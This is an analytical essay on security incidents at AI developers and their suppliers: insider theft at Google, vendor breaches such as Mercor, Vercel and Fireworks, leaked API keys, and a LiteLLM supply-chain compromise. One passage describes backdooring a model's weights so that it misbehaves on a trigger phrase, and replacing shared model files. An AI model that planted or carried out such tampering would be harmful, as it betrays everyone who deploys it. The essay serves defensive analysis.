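Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, under his own name. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said Ding moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

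Published figures for the size of the theft vary because they count different things. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500 files, a 2025 indictment gives more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial came to more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. Ding therefore took knowledge of how to build the infrastructure that a training pipeline runs on. The descriptions of the files don't include model weights, and prosecutors didn't accuse him of altering anything in Google's pipeline.

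A phisher would have needed a login, a way to get from that login to the files, and a way to get the files out. Ding already had the first two through his job. In the invented example of an attack path, the phisher completes the whole path 4.2% of the time, while an employee who already has access faces only the last step and succeeds 30% of the time. Theft by an insider is therefore more likely than theft by a phisher if there is more than a 14% chance that somebody with the right access is willing to steal. Hardware keys cut the phisher's overall chance to 0.24%, which lowers that threshold to 0.8%. As a company gets better at stopping deception, willing insiders make up more of its remaining risk.

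Getting the data out was also easier for Ding than it would be for a thief of weights. At 3 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of plain text could be sent out in 15 hours under RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Chip blueprints take up more space than text, but Ding had almost a year to transfer the files.

Ding deceived Google only to hide what he was doing. Prosecutors said he never told the company about his roles at two Chinese technology firms, one of which he founded. While he was in China promoting his firm, an intern scanned his badge at Google so that he would seem to be in the office.

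It is less clear whether anyone recruited Ding. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says the thefts began when a young Chinese company was courting him. NDTV Profit dates talks about a job as the company's chief technology officer to around June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, and Mint places the offer several months after that upload. If the courtship came first, an outsider may have persuaded a loyal employee to steal, and screening for such approaches would help. It would not help if Ding was already collecting material and the job gave him somewhere to use it.

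A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him in October. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, nearly two years after the first upload, which shows how slowly such thefts can come to light. The short sentence may do little to deter an engineer who expects to run a company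 on the proceeds.

In a more recent case, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room at its San Francisco headquarters. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege an OpenAI engineer who had joined in July 2025 put it there two days earlier, in a room he was not authorised to enter. Five days after the discovery, he allegedly left a bag elsewhere in the building, and security staff found his wallet, his identity card and a second device inside. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that OpenAI dismissed him and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

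These allegations are unproven. He is charged with intercepting conversations, which doesn't require prosecutors to show that he was working for anyone else. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. But a device like this would be of little use for stealing weights. Executives in that room discussed research and product plans, the kind of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider hard to contain.

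Attackers can also target employees without winning their trust or cooperation. In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against a Russian man for acting as a foreign agent against a technology and defence company. A source identified the company as Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and armies and does not develop frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*, he allegedly photographed employees' screens in a coffee shop near the company's offices and followed one woman for nearly 50 kilometres. The FBI found ten handwritten addresses, at least five of which had links to employees' homes. A person familiar with the company's thinking called the attempted breach unsuccessful, and there is no report that he obtained any model or access to a pipeline. Prosecutors said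 the motive was Palantir's support for Ukraine, so the case is better evidence of how far a state may go than of who wants AI models.

The security measures that AI companies have made public mostly address spies and insiders. Constantin, drawing on the *Financial Times*, describes turnstiles and tented areas at OpenAI, a building at Meta that most staff may not enter, and former intelligence officers at Anthropic who watch for risks among its employees. Anthropic also paused the training of a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Reporters have little reason to write about ordinary office equipment such as mail filters and hardware keys, so these accounts don't show that the companies worry less about phishing.

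### Which cases become public

No one reported that an attacker in these cases obtained weights or pipeline access by deceiving a developer's own employee. The lack of such reports is only limited reassurance, because the victim usually decides whether a case becomes public. OpenAI had good reason to publish an attack that its filter had stopped, but a company that had lost a checkpoint would have reasons to stay silent and might not know about the loss.

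A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the public record. Suppose attackers run 1,000 campaigns against AI companies, and 100 succeed. Companies publish one in 20 of the failures, but discover and publish only one in 200 of the successes. The public would then read about some 45 failed campaigns, and would have a 61% chance of reading about no successful ones. A reader might reasonably conclude that deception hardly ever works, when it works one time in ten. The true success rate can't be reliably estimated from only a few published cases.

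Some successful attacks become public when they involve another organisation's people or systems, as with the incidents at vendors Mixpanel and Mercor and the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model. An outside firm that has to warn several customers is less able to keep a breach secret than a developer that has lost its own files.

Once prosecutors charge an insider, the company no longer controls what is disclosed, and the defence can challenge the evidence. Ding's lawyers did so, and his espionage convictions were overturned. No court has tested the attribution of the 2024 phishing campaign, which rests on much weaker evidence than prosecutors had against Ding. Insider cases are therefore better proven than phishing cases. Successful insider thefts are probably also more likely to become public, because an insider leaves behind a name, a badge record and an employment contract,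 while a foreign hacker may never face a court. Comparing the number of known insider thefts with the number of known successful deceptions would therefore overstate the danger from insiders by an unknown amount.

Security firms' reports add another bias. Proofpoint sees the attacks that pass through the email systems it protects, and it sells protection against them. It has no comparable view of phone calls to help desks or messages on personal social media accounts, so the cases it publishes will be mostly email cases, regardless of which methods attackers prefer. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and it was candid about the limits of its attribution.

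Companies and governments probably know more than they publish. RAND's interviewees from national security said this was true of attacks by well-resourced states. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of incidents and threat intelligence as the second-highest priority in AI security, after a national strategy for deterring attacks by other states. Such sharing helped in the 2024 campaign, when OpenAI found out who was writing to its employees only because another organisation's security team told it.

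## Cases in which a vendor, contractor or customer was the way in

Outside firms have their own logins to AI developers' systems and often their own copies of the developers' data. When attackers break into one of these firms, it usually has to warn its clients, and some of the warnings become public. Readers can use them to follow several attacks from the initial break-in to whatever the attackers reached, though the companies often explain the break-in least.

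### A text message and a list of customers

In 2025, OpenAI used Mixpanel's software to record how people used the site where programmers manage their accounts for OpenAI's models. That November, hackers broke into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, according to Mixpanel's findings as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). They exported a file about OpenAI's users.

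OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the file could contain: names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account numbers. The file held no passwords, API keys, session tokens or conversations with models. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November (8 November according to SiliconANGLE) and gave OpenAI the file on 25 November. OpenAI told the public a day later, stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its vendors.

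This is a confirmed case of deception at a vendor, but the attacker did not get close to any model. The file was mainly useful for preparing another attack. It identified people with OpenAI developer accounts, many of whom must hold API keys, and a false message looks more genuine if it quotes the right account number. OpenAI warned its users about such messages. It reported no attack of this kind at the time, but a phishing victim would rarely be able to tell where the sender had found the address.

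### From a supplier of training data to a restricted model

Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). At the start of April 2026, it confirmed a breach. The attackers got in through a tampered version of LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The malicious code arrived inside a program that Mercor's engineers had good reason to trust, so the attackers didn't have to deceive anyone at the company.

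What the attackers took is less certain. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026) gives a reported total of four terabytes, including source code, database records, internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Part of that list describes material on a leak site. A supplier like Mercor also learns what its clients are trying to teach their models and how they judge the answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want developers to compartmentalise this kind of know-how.

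No one has confirmed whether the thieves got any of it. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) traces the news about Meta to a single outlet, WIRED. A client that suspends work evidently takes the possibility of theft seriously, but it may know no more than anyone else about what was taken.

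Some of the stolen material seems to have been useful within days. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave access to some 50 organisations for defensive work. Members of a private Discord group started using it the same day. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises its reporting.

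One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and that job gave the group some access to a vendor's systems. The group also needed the model's web address, which the members guessed from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group knew these naming habits partly from data other hackers had taken from Mercor.

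The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it could use the model. Bloomberg is the only source for everything else about the route, and the many articles that repeat its account add no further evidence. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. This statement confirms the investigation, but not the contractor's role or the link to Mercor.

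No report describes anyone deceiving the contractor, who may have been a willing participant. If so, Mythos is an insider case in which the insider worked for an outside company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* concludes from it that social engineering is a crucial method of attack, but the known facts don't support that. A guessed address also shouldn't be enough to open a restricted model. If the server had checked whether the account was allowed to use that model, the guess would presumably have led to an error message.

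The group gained use of the model. There is no report that anybody copied the weights, so the word "leaked" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article is misleading. Anthropic could still cut off the access and examine its logs. But the group had already been using Mythos for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, reportedly for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, to avoid attracting attention.

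David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. A leak can be likely even when each person is very unlikely to share access. If 5,000 people each have a one-in-5,000 chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Lindner also believes that China has already reached the model, because a random online group managed to. His worry about how easy the break-in was is reasonable, but there is no evidence that China has reached the model.

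### Keys that customers leave with a supplier

Around the same time, an attacker got into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, through an even smaller company, Context.ai. A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's office assistant with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's statement in The Hacker News (2026). Granting such permissions creates an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another on a user's behalf. In March 2026, an intruder broke into Context.ai's systems and probably took its users' tokens.

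Vercel (2026) confirms that the attacker then took over the employee's Google work account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems that held customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include API keys and database passwords. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, a setting that prevented anyone from reading them back. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their keys and said it had found no tampering with the software packages it publishes.

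Two further claims have much weaker support. One customer said OpenAI had warned them about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's first bulletin, but Trend Micro (2026) found no evidence of this beyond the customer's own account. Trend Micro also classed as unverified the claim that someone linked to ShinyHunters was selling the stolen data. The Hacker News gives the asking price as $2 million.

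The Vercel employee may have been careless, but nobody deceived them, since Context.ai was a real company with a real product. A hardware key would not have helped, because the token already existed and worked without a new login. The useful control was a restriction on which outside applications employees could connect, which Vercel's administrators could have set.

Another breach hit Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor AI systems and stores the API keys they use to access various developers' models. On 4 May 2026, it received a report of suspicious behaviour and found that hackers had got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust confirmed harm to one customer, while three more saw suspicious jumps in their use of AI services. Braintrust recommended that every customer replace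 its stored keys. How the hackers got into the account is unknown.

Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, which sells protection against this sort of problem, told SecurityWeek that each such tool becomes a "credential warehouse". The phrase is apt, though most of the credentials only let a thief query a model at a customer's expense. That can cost the customer a great deal of money without bringing the thief any closer to the weights.

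An outside evaluator's API key could matter more than an ordinary customer's, since evaluators sometimes test unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, disclosed the theft of a single API key (METR, 2026). In response, it clarified its rules for employees and contractors, particularly on putting METR's credentials or data on machines that METR doesn't run. In early May 2026, hackers looking for internal data also began a sustained campaign against METR, which learned of it from a tip.

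Outsiders often seem to be the ones who notice these attacks. METR received a tip-off, Anthropic was responding to a journalist's report, and Northflank, another hosting company, heard about its breach in October from the security firm Wiz. A thief who logs in with a valid key looks like a customer, so the first visible sign may be an unusual bill or a key on sale elsewhere.

### Two breaches at Fireworks

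Fireworks AI trains and runs models, mostly open-weight ones, for more than 10,000 customers. Attackers broke into it twice in October 2026, and the damage spread to its customers and, through one customer, to that customer's own users.

Fireworks discovered the earlier intrusion on 6 October. The attackers had used internal credentials, which Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) says belonged to an employee. It is unknown how they obtained the credentials, though phishing, malware on a laptop or a password in an exposed file would explain it. They used the credentials to reach billing records and customers' stored secrets, including environment variables for jobs that evaluate models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group's motive was financial.

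The later intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed that day. It hasn't named the provider in the published accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack on the provider began with a person or a software flaw.

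Uber had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks that held images of drivers' licences. Intruders took the images on 7 October, one day after Fireworks spotted the attack and two days before it told Uber. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that, according to Uber's lawyers, the storage area had alerts switched on, but none went off because the intruders used valid credentials and data flows that the breach at Fireworks had made possible. State notices list at least 16,236 affected drivers, and the Russian business magazine Инк puts the total at nearly 150,000.

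Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to sort the questions its users put to AI. A hack of Fireworks exposed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no names attached, but they still contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords or keys, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

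The attack that spread furthest ran through Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies shared, and the key could only read files. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) sets out Cursor's account of what happened after attackers got hold of it:

1. They copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. A few contained customers' credentials in plain text.
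2. Those credentials opened some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, which held support messages and archived code.
3. By 29 October, the attackers had a stolen internal credential that could publish to Cursor's marketplace for extensions. They used it to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a tampered copy.
4. For about 11 hours, up to 5,000 users received the copy, which tried to open their computers to the attackers.

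Cursor estimated that the last step would not have worked on most machines, because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor removed the tampered copy, rebuilt the marketplace and replaced its credentials.

A key that could only read files led, in a few steps, to the power to publish software. An engineer setting its permissions would have considered it fairly harmless. What it gave access to depended on what other people had left in the files, which the engineer couldn't easily know. The session records were also a model artefact, because they came from users who hadn't turned on a privacy setting, and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* notes that such users' data could go into training.

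These breaches were part of a wave of attacks. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI programmers that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One of them, Zeabur, announced that it would close as a result. The attackers mostly sought environment variables, apparently to run AI models at other people's expense or resell the access. Wiz found no flaw common to the platforms and too little evidence to blame one group for all the attacks.

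### Recipients who passed the weights on

Some organisations receive the weights themselves, so the weights can leak without a break-in. Two older cases show how little a developer can do about a recipient who decides to share them.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. An approved recipient was most likely the source. Meta had no way to recall the files, and that summer it released a successor to almost anyone who wanted it.

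A model from the French company Mistral leaked through a customer. In January 2024, it appeared on Hugging Face with unusually good results and no named maker. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon explained that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. The watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, couldn't undo the leak, but it could help identify a leaker, which may deter others.

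Neither leak is known to have involved deception or a stolen credential. Better logins would not have helped, since the recipients were supposed to have the files. A developer worried about this route has to give out fewer copies, or keep the model on its own servers and let outsiders send it questions. It then faces the milder problem that Anthropic had with Mythos.

### Has anyone stolen a model?

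The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model in 2024. The two findings are consistent if a leak by an authorised recipient doesn't count as theft.

That distinction makes sense legally, but it matters less for security because the developer loses control of the file either way. On the broader meaning, the statement was already wrong when it appeared, because Mistral's chief executive had confirmed the leak almost two years earlier. Even on the narrower meaning, NovelAI is an exception, a small company whose image-generating model began to circulate in 2022 after a break-in. The statement is easiest to defend if it covers only break-ins at the developers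 of leading general-purpose models.

The Fireworks case makes it harder to say that the statement held through 2026. The company told customers that intruders had accessed "incomplete model weights and datasets" in a limited number of accounts. ITPro links this to the breach of 6 October, while Инк mentions weights in its account of the later breach. "Incomplete" could mean models still in training or files with parts missing, and the intruders may have accessed the files without copying them. The models probably included customers' own versions of open models, so most of their weights may already have been public.

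The part that wasn't public could still be worth stealing, and it may be small. If a company adapts an open model with a 200-megabyte fine-tuned add-on, a thief could copy the add-on in 27 minutes at 1 megabit a second. A full terabyte would take 93 days at that speed, so an egress limit designed for terabytes wouldn't stop the theft of the add-on.

By the end of 2026, a company had admitted that intruders had reached some customers' partial weights. No one had publicly confirmed that an outsider had stolen the complete weights of a frontier model, either through a vendor or directly.

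Claims of "no evidence" also need to be treated with care in the first weeks after a breach. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data, but later said that datasets and incomplete models were affected. Notion's developers first believed that only artificial test data was involved, but six days later they had confirmed the loss of real conversations. Vercel found more compromised accounts when it widened its search. OpenAI added some ChatGPT users to its description of the Mixpanel breach, though it had notified them all at the start. None of this suggests bad faith, since investigators can only report what they have looked at so far. Anthropic's April statement on Mythos was also an early one, so it needs the same care.

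### Why attackers go through suppliers

The table compares how each break-in began and how close it came to a model.

| Breach | How the attackers got in | Evidence for that step | Closest they came to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Phishing by text message | Mixpanel's finding | Contact details of OpenAI's customers |
| Mercor | Tampered outside software | Mercor's statement | Possibly clients' training methods |
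| Mythos Preview | Contractor's access and a guessed address | Bloomberg only | Use of a restricted model |
| Vercel | Token taken from an AI tool | Both companies | Customers' stored keys |
| Braintrust | Unknown | None | Customers' keys to AI models |
| Fireworks, 6 October | Internal credentials, source unknown | Fireworks | Incomplete weights and datasets |
| Fireworks, 24 October | Through a cloud provider | Fireworks | Datasets and other AI-related data |

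Only the Mixpanel breach began with a known deception. Nearly every attack involved credentials, but attackers mostly found them or stole them from a computer. Phishing could explain some or all of the three cases without a known cause (Braintrust, the employee's credentials at Fireworks and the cloud provider). If it explained all three, deception would account for four of the seven cases.

Suppliers often have less money for security than their clients, and their staff may have weaker logins. A vendor with high staff turnover may be tempted to let several workers share an account, which makes it difficult to see who did what or to cancel one person's access. These are plausible general reasons why attackers get in through vendors, but the case reports contain little about login methods and nothing that proves shared accounts were to blame.

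There is better evidence that suppliers have more access than they need. The Vercel employee gave Context.ai full permissions. Cybernews reports that after its breaches, Fireworks removed unnecessary privileges and made it harder to create new credentials. This implies that some accounts had too much access. A client's alarms may also miss an intruder who uses a supplier's valid credentials, as Uber's alarms did.

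Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) found criminals using credentials that other groups had stolen in supply-chain attacks months earlier. A client that waits for signs of trouble in its own systems before replacing its keys may therefore act too late.

The other attraction of a supplier is its number of clients. Mixpanel had more than 29,000 customers, and one break-in at Mercor potentially exposed three competing AI developers. But how much this helps depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of breaking into a supplier and a 10% chance of breaking into a developer. Once inside the supplier, the attacker has a 1% chance of finding something valuable about any particular client, compared with a 20% chance inside the developer.

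In an invented example, a supplier has 100 clients, one of which is an AI developer. An attempt on the supplier has a 0.4% chance of producing a valuable find from any given client, and a direct attempt on the developer has a 2% chance. A spy who wants that developer's model therefore has better odds attacking the developer directly. A criminal who will take any client's keys does better at the supplier, with an expected 0.4 valuable finds per attempt compared with 0.02 at the developer. This fits the pattern of 2026, in which financially motivated groups collected keys from platforms with many customers and mostly got customer and business data. It also fits the low scores that RAND's experts gave to vendors as a route to weights for attackers less capable than a state.

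The 1% figure would be far too low for a supplier that stores or runs the model, because such a supplier may hold everything the spy wants, behind defences the developer doesn't control. RAND's third security level bans third-party access to weights, which would exclude such a supplier, but a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company would find the ban very hard to follow.

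## Leaked keys: what scans and incidents show

In most of the supplier break-ins, the attackers used a credential they had obtained without tricking anyone. Credentials made for programs leak easily because engineers copy them between laptops, servers and scripts, and every copy works as well as the original.

### How keys escape

A programmer testing a script may paste an API key into the code and forget to remove it before publishing. Deleting the key from the code afterwards does little good, because Git, the system most programmers use to record changes, keeps every earlier version. Anyone who has already copied the repository has those versions too.

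Other tools keep old material in similar ways. A notebook, a document in which researchers combine code with its results, saves whatever the code printed, including any keys. A container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, consists of layers, so a file that an engineer deletes from the top layer can remain in the one below. A public demo of a model needs a key to reach that model, and a careless author may leave the key where any visitor can read it. The logs of an automated build sometimes include the build's settings. Malware on a laptop collects the keys it finds in files and browsers.

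Keys are even more common in private systems. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding exposed keys, reports that internal repositories are about six times more likely than public ones to have keys written into their code. About 28% of the incidents in its data began in chat and other collaboration tools. Outsiders can't see these keys, but an attacker who has phished one employee can search for them, so a login with limited access may lead to credentials with much broader access.

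The damage a leaked key can do depends on what it gives access to, whether it can write as well as read, and how long it works. A key that can only read one folder and expires within an hour is probably useless by the time a stranger finds it. A key that can write to a whole account and never expires stays dangerous until somebody revokes it, even if someone takes down the page where it appeared.

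Many owners never revoke leaked keys. Of the keys that GitGuardian knew were valid in 2022, 64% still worked in 2026. If owners revoked keys at a steady pace, half would still work after roughly five or six years. The pace is probably not steady, because an owner who hasn't revoked a key in the first month may well never do so. In that case, the remaining keys would last even longer.

### What the scans found

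In November 2023, Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI applications, searched GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face for text that looked like Hugging Face access tokens. Its researchers then used Hugging Face's own service to check whether each token worked, whose it was and what it allowed, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*.

Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* states that 655 organisations' tokens could write to their repositories, but SecurityWeek quotes Lasso as saying that 655 users' tokens had write permission and that 77 of those extended to organisations. Fewer than 5% of the tokens could therefore change an organisation's files, but even this smaller number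 is alarming because the affected repositories included those of Meta's Llama 2 and two other well-known open models, Pythia and Bloom.

In 2025, Wiz examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms, and found verified leaks at 65% of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*. One firm with only 14 members and no public repositories had leaked keys, while another with 60 public repositories had leaked none. According to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*, Wiz searched places that routine scanners often skip, such as each repository's full history and its copies, even deleted ones.

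A company counts toward the 65% if it leaked even one key, so the figure can be high even if few programmers make this mistake. A firm with 200 programmers would have a 65% chance of at least one leak if each of them had about a 1-in-190 chance of leaving a key exposed. The keys also varied in value. Expert Insights' *Top AI Companies Are Leaking API Secrets On GitHub, Says Wiz* (2025) lists keys to Hugging Face and to Weights & Biases, where researchers record their training runs, but also to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Wiz warned that some of the leaks could expose private models and training data, but this doesn't mean that two thirds of the companies had left their models open.

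The largest count, in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), covers all of public GitHub. It found 28,649,024 new secrets (passwords, tokens and keys) in public code in 2025, up 34% in a year. Public commits, or saved changes, rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, so the rate of leaks fell by about 6%, to about one secret for every 68 commits. GitGuardian prefers to measure leaks per developer, which are rising because the number of developers has grown more slowly than the number of secrets.

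GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked keys to AI services, 81% more than in 2024, a much faster rise than that in commits. Surely part of the reason is that more people use these services. GitGuardian adds that GitHub's Push Protection, which blocks a commit when it recognises a key, is much more likely to miss keys from newer AI vendors. About 3.2% of commits written with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code contained secrets, twice the usual rate, though GitGuardian acknowledges that the cause may be inexperienced programmers rather than the tool.

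These counts include every detected secret, and some will have expired or never worked. For about 46% of the critical ones, the vendor offers no way to check whether they work. Most of the AI keys presumably belong to customers, so they give access to a customer's account with a model developer but not to the developer's own systems.

Lasso, Wiz and GitGuardian sell products meant to help with the problem they measured, so they have an incentive to report the most alarming total. SecurityWeek notes that third parties run some scans of GitHub for marketing. The three companies' findings that particular keys worked are more trustworthy, because the affected companies could check them.

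### Keys that led to models

Microsoft's AI researchers published a storage link on GitHub so that others could download their image-recognition models. The link contained an access token that should have let visitors read only one folder. In June 2023, researchers at Wiz found that the token gave full control over an entire storage account of 38 terabytes. The account held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody had extended it to 2051. Microsoft revoked it two days after Wiz reported it.

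A narrower token would have prevented nearly all of this, because the researchers wanted to share only the models. A shorter lifetime would also have helped, as long as nobody renewed the token by habit. Scanning alone didn't work. Microsoft later said an automated scan had found the link, but that the finding had been marked as a false alarm.

An employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left an API key on GitHub in early 2025. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that it worked with at least 60 private or specially tuned models, some of them apparently made for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian had emailed the employee on 2 March, yet the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. In July, Krebs reported that a member of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team had exposed another xAI key, which worked with more than four dozen models.

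Automatic revocation would have closed the first leak on the day it was found, without depending on one employee to read an email. Some services already cancel a key when GitHub notifies them that it has appeared in public code. Companies hesitate to do this everywhere because revoking a key also stops every legitimate program that uses it. As far as anyone has reported, the xAI keys let people query the models but not download them.

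The clearest loss of weights is the 2022 break-in at NovelAI, a small company with an image-generating model. NovelAI said an intruder had entered its GitHub account and other repositories. Its source code and models soon circulated on file-sharing networks, and hobbyists ran them at home and built new models from them. The case is weak evidence about leaked keys because NovelAI's announcement didn't explain how the intruder got in, though it is better evidence of what happens when weights are stored where anyone with a code-repository login can reach them. Image models of that generation took up only a few gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can carry in minutes.

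### Changing a model without copying it

The main risk from the Llama 2 tokens that Lasso found was their write permission, since Meta was already giving the weights away. Deployers usually download a model by name, and the server sends whichever file is currently stored under that name. An attacker who replaces the file can therefore reach every deployer who later downloads the model that way.

The replacement may carry a hidden program, because some older model formats let a file contain code that runs as soon as a computer loads it. The models in Microsoft's exposed storage account used such a format. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the model's weights, but moving to it created a vulnerability at Hugging Face, which ran a bot to convert users' models. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, researchers found a way to imitate the bot, so they could have proposed changes to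 any model whose owner trusted the bot, and replaced users' models.

An attacker can also alter the weights, for example by training the model further so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. This takes more skill, and a user is less likely to notice it. There is no public report that anyone tampered with the models in Lasso's study or in Microsoft's account.

An egress limit doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker sends data in rather than taking it out. The developer can make the tokens that download models read-only and keep the few tokens with write access off laptops and out of notebooks. A deployer can record the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that changes if any part of the file does, and refuse any file that doesn't match. A digital signature provides a similar check for new versions, as long as the stolen key can't also produce signatures.

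### From one stolen key to thousands of machines

Tampering spreads much faster through software packages than through models, because developers' machines install new versions automatically. In 2026, one chain of such attacks reached LiteLLM, free software that attackers later used to get into Mercor.

The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner from the company Aqua Security. In late February, attackers took a privileged token from Trivy's misconfigured build system. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish an altered scanner and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to malicious code. Systems that requested one of those versions received the malicious code, but the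 scan still ran as usual, so nothing looked wrong.

LiteLLM's build system used Trivy without specifying a version, and it kept the keys for publishing LiteLLM in an environment that every build step shared. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), concluded in *Security Townhall Updates* that the compromised scanner had read those keys. On 24 March, the attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the index from which most Python programmers download packages. The altered code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the machines that installed it.

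Nobody appears to have deceived LiteLLM's maintainers. The company's first notice, *Security Update* (2026), raised the possibility that attackers had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account, which could have meant phishing, but the later explanation points to the build system. Aqua doesn't describe any deception at Trivy either. The attackers used machine credentials throughout, so giving every maintainer a hardware key would not have stopped them.

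LiteLLM reported in its notice that the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 installations, even if every one fetched an altered version.

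Several ordinary controls would have broken the chain, each at a different point:

| Control | Where it would have stopped the attack |
|---|---|
| Complete revocation on 1 March | Before the attackers could alter Trivy |
| A fixed version of the scanner | Before the altered scanner ran in LiteLLM's build |
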